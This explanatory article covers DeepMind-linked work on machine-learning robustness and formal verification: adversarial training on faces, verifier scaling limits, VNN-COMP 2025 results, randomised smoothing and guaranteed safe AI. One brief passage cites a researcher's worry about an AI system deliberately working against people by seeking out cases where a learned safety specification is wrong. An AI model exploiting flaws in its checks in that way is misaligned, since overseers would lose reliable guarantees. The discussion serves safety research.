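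They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. Some of the numbers control coarse features such as pose, while others control finer ones, mainly colour. The method first finds numbers that reproduce a photograph. It then keeps the coarse features fixed and searches for fine ones that make the classifier answer wrongly. The classifier then trains on the resulting face.

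This training reduced a smile detector's error rate on unmodified photographs from 9.78% to 7.71%. When the researchers searched for misleading variants of each test photograph, their detector was 74.55% accurate, compared with 18.60% for an ordinary detector and 23.51% for one trained on random variants. Adversarial training on pixels reached up to 60.93%, although it didn't target make-up or skin tone. The test used the same generator as the training, StyleGAN, so it is weak evidence about changes that StyleGAN can't produce.

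In an experiment with coloured digits, searching beat random variation when the data were heavily skewed towards one colour. The researchers trained the generator on digits that were 99.9% red, then tested simple classifiers on red, green and blue ones. Random variation gave 53.56% accuracy because it rarely produced green or blue digits. Searching for colours that the classifier got wrong gave 85.00%. When all three colours were equally common in the generator's data, random variation was slightly better.

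The method depends on someone deciding which features are irrelevant. In the smile experiment, brighter skin and rosy cheeks made the ordinary detector more likely to classify a face as smiling. The researchers suspected that it was responding to signs of flash photography, which is common at events where people smile. Colour does help predict smiling in those photographs, but the researchers wanted the detector to ignore it.

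### Specification-driven machine learning

In a 2020 talk at EAGxVirtual, an online conference of the effective altruism movement, Qin presented this as one example of "specification-driven machine learning". She had used a similar phrase in her paper on nonlinear specifications, which expressed hope for "specification-driven AI". She argued that a model trained on limited data picks up accidental patterns and biases, and will keep them unless its designers specify otherwise. She concluded that designers should enforce the properties a system needs, such as obeying the laws of physics or protecting the privacy of people in the training data, whether or not the data contain those properties.

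Qin said that training against changes in meaning had cut the difference in accuracy between two groups with different skin tones from 33% to 3.8%. The only source for these figures is the talk, which didn't include the size of either group or the accuracy for each. The paper on faces reports results for all test images together. A gap can shrink because accuracy falls for the favoured group, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that the classifier improved for both groups.

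On fairness more generally, Qin said that her team would take a definition from someone who knew the subject better and then try to satisfy it. The desired property in the group's proofs also comes from outside. But she told the audience that "our metrics will always be flawed" and described progress as a cycle in which researchers train a classifier, discover that their measure misses something such as robustness, add it to the measure and train again. She wanted testing to be more rigorous than training, since a model trained against one attacker may meet a stronger one.

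She proposed handling deployment the same way. Developers would first check known requirements, such as robustness in a self-driving car's vision system. They would then release the system on a small scale, turn the problems they find into new specifications, and expand only gradually. In her view, nobody can know before deployment whether testing was sufficient.

Small releases work well for finding fairly common problems that nobody thought to specify. They are much less useful for finding rare disasters, which the group's guided search for failures was meant to catch.

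When asked about regulating powerful machine learning, Qin called it "very, very important". She explained that a classifier can beat the best scores on the usual measures and still behave in completely unexpected ways, so somebody has to make sure it meets certain specifications. She did not say which specifications the law should require or who should check them.

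## Could this approach make advanced AI safe, and do its proofs scale to large models?

The group tested its methods on image classifiers, simulated agents and a pendulum, but it was also thinking about more powerful systems. In the 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues predicted that good tests and verifiers would become harder for people to design as AI systems grew more complex. They hoped that AI could take over some of this work, so that checking could keep up with the systems. They also wanted systems that start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from feedback on their behaviour.

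DeepMind had a separate team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle solve any problem. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Kohli described that team and his own as sister teams that shared techniques. He said that near-term and long-term problems were "quite similar" at a basic level, and rejected the idea that safety work hinders progress. He argued that someone who drives a kilometre without a seatbelt will probably arrive, but that on a drive around the world a seatbelt makes a real difference to who finishes.

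Kohli did think that general systems raise a new problem, because people would need a language in which they could specify anything they might want. A narrow system needs only a limited language for its specification, such as pixels and labels. He gave the example of describing a car as something with four wheels that moves, and then finding that a child's scooter fits the description. People can correct each other because they share most of their concepts, but a machine may not share them.

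Qin was more reserved when an audience member at her 2020 talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, asked about long-term risks. She called them "equally important" but said she had "less of a professional opinion" on them. For near-term problems, she could write down formulas and train a network to satisfy them, but she said her imagination failed her on long-term ones, some of which might still be undiscovered.

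### Specifying what people want

Kohli expected specification to be harder than proof. As he told Wiblin and Harris, "you can only verify what you can specify." If someone can write a concept as an equation, a verifier can check the network against it. Physicists have an equation for the energy of a pendulum, but nobody has one for "cat", let alone "harm".

In the Alignment Newsletter in June 2019, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed Kohli's comparison of machine learning to ordinary software, where engineers have spent decades learning to find and remove bugs. Shah liked the comparison but thought it didn't hold for advanced AI. Mistakes in traffic-light software and advanced AI could be equally harmful, but engineers can probably state formally what traffic lights must never do, while nobody can formally specify what we want from advanced AI. Shah acknowledged that Kohli saw learning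 specifications as a key area of research, but still considered the lack of a formal specification a difference in kind from earlier problems.

Learning the specification doesn't remove the difficulty. Let F be the property people actually care about, which nobody can write down, and let G be a network trained on human judgements to approximate it. Suppose a verifier proves that G(x, y) ≤ −e for every permitted input x and its output y. This guarantees that F(x, y) ≤ 0 only if G is never wrong by more than e on those inputs. That is another worst-case claim about a trained network, and nobody can prove it without a definition of F to compare with G. People can check G only on examples, and the group's work began with the observation that a network can do well on examples and still fail badly.

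An imperfect G is more useful for falsification. If a search finds behaviour that G scores as harmful, a person can check whether it is. A mistake in G can then waste time or cause the search to miss a failure, but it doesn't produce a false guarantee.

In the same issue, Shah wrote that an AI system seemed extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He worried much more about a system that deliberately works against people. Such a system would have a reason to look for the cases where G is wrong.

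### Why proofs get harder as networks grow

Even with a perfect specification, someone has to prove that the network satisfies it. Around 2019, complete verifiers typically handled networks with a few thousand parameters, and incomplete ones handled several hundred thousand.

Complete verifiers struggle because there can be too many cases to check. Once a verifier fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 undecided ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but not always. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Researchers proved this by translating a standard family of logic puzzles into networks, so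 a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

This result concerns the worst case, and practical cases may be easier. The 2025 verification competition included 100 of these translated puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and three tools solved them all. Kohli had made a similar argument about ordinary software. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers have good tools that can do so for many programs.

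Incomplete verifiers avoid the explosion of cases, but their errors grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, each of which lies between −2 and 2. The second layer adds those results to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation doesn't account for both results depending on the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width. If a network repeats this pair of layers ten times, the final range is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the true width.

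Better methods, such as CROWN, track how each value depends on the original input. They get this example exactly right, but they still lose some precision at each undecided ReLU. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's internal bounds with interval bounds, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) tested whether a better solver could close the gap. They used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately. These bounds were not much better than those of the fast methods, so the weakness lay in the relaxation itself. Later verifiers overcame this limit by splitting the problem into cases, as GenBaB does, or by adding constraints that link several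 neurons, but both approaches take more computation.

Memory also limits how far these proofs scale. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for an artificial network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. This took 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 on each of two. They also completed a proof for a photograph classifier spread across two processors. But when the verifier splits a problem into cases, extra variables for each neuron take up most of the memory, and dividing the weights between processors doesn't reduce those variables.

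### What verifiers can prove now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2026, did on five of those sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box of sentence vectors | 433 | 647 | 0 |
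| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules for turn advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label for changes of up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label for small changes | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 17 | 1 | 0 |

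The largest network here is hundreds of times the size of those that incomplete verifiers handled in 2019, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has only 18 verification problems, and some of them allow so few pixels to change that most ReLUs have only one possible state.

The vision transformers are more relevant to current AI because language models are also transformers. They have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet the tool left more than a third of their problems unsettled. Transformers use an operation called attention, which multiplies internal values together and passes them through a softmax. The verifier therefore has to relax products and exponentials inside the network, as Qin's method had to do in the specification. The benchmark's designers made these transformers easier to verify by giving them only two or three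 layers and a simpler kind of normalisation. But they also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

Verifiers are programs, so even when a proof method is sound, the software that implements it can have bugs. All 50 properties in one competition set were false, and their violations were hidden so that ordinary attacks would miss them. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the set, found all 50 violations. Two other verifiers wrongly reported properties as true, NeuralSAT in 12 cases and CORA in 18.

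### Proofs about language

The sentence classifiers come closest to a language task. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small classifier then labels the list. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The proof covers every point in that box, including many that may match no real sentence. It doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model itself.

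Proving a property of every possible prompt is far harder. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, consider a verifier that can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. In the worst case, the number of inputs it must try is proportional to the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

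A verifier that can inspect the weights might do better, and Agarwal and colleagues propose converting the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine for which good checking methods exist. Their conversion covers single-layer transformers. It begins by running the network on every combination of two strings up to a chosen length, so the number of strings grows exponentially here too. For models whose weights are secret, they offer a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are distributed much like an automaton's. The test could miss a very rare dangerous response, because such a response would hardly affect the distribution.

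### Guarantees from sampling

Some methods scale better because they accept a small chance of error. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation smaller than

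R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The formula is proven and applies to a network of any size because it doesn't use the weights. But nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance that the limit was too high and the certificate therefore unjustified. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input, a change of that size alters each pixel value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, which is small in the terms used for the earlier experiments.

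Other statistical guarantees are weaker because they cover most inputs rather than all of them. One competition tool, NNV, included a method of this kind for larger networks and probably used it on the CIFAR-100 problems. It reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 problems, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found violations in 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. A guarantee that covers only most inputs also gives less protection against someone who deliberately looks for a failure, because they will not choose inputs at random.

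### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious recent proposal covers the consequences of a network's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed combining a verifier with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

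Small versions of this already exist. The networks in the competition's cersyve problems, which concern safety certificates, include a controller and the equations of the system it controls. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six, but these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of the AI company Anthropic, argued against this approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objected, among other things, that even a model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools. The competition results support this objection. The best tool still failed in many cases on the vision transformers, and a model with three billion parameters would be about 40,000 times the size of the largest of them.

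Another objection is that proofs often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Hatfield-Dodds said this makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant", which is too strong, because some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding. The problem is real, though, since Kaulen and colleagues found violations that appeared on one type of hardware and disappeared on another.

His third objection is that reality is partly unknown, so nobody can write a complete world model. Another set of competition problems shows the difficulty on a small scale. The verifier had to prove that a controller keeps a flying quadrotor stable. To make the problem manageable, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest, but the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that network is accurate.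 A world model for a chatbot would have to describe what people do with the chatbot's answers, which is much harder to model than flight.

Supporters of guaranteed safety have a good answer to the objection about size. They can ask the large model to write a smaller program or controller, then verify that instead. This could work well for a power grid or an aircraft, where engineers have good equations and can define failure. It works less well for a general assistant, which is useful because it can do tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

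### Can AI write the proofs?

This answer depends on AI being able to write programs and prove them correct, which it did poorly in mid-2025. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) includes results from Verina, a test in which models write code, a formal specification and a proof. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a sound and complete specification 51.0% of the time, but a successful proof only 3.6% of the time.

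AI has since become far better at writing proofs, which partly fulfils the hope in the 2019 post that AI would help with verification. AI could also use this ability to produce verified software, or to prove that a verifier has none of the kinds of bugs the competition exposed.

It helps less with a large trained network. A mathematical theorem usually has a short statement and a structure that a proof can use, but a theorem about a language model would have to refer to billions of weights that training did not adjust to be easy to reason about. A short proof may not exist, even if the model is safe. A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the stated theorem, so someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes what people want.

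Developers therefore still rely on tests, monitoring and judgements about what a model can do for their most capable models. In her 2020 talk, Qin also described tests rather than proofs for the systems DeepMind meant to deploy. She said people first decided which specifications a system should satisfy, then rigorously tested whether it did.
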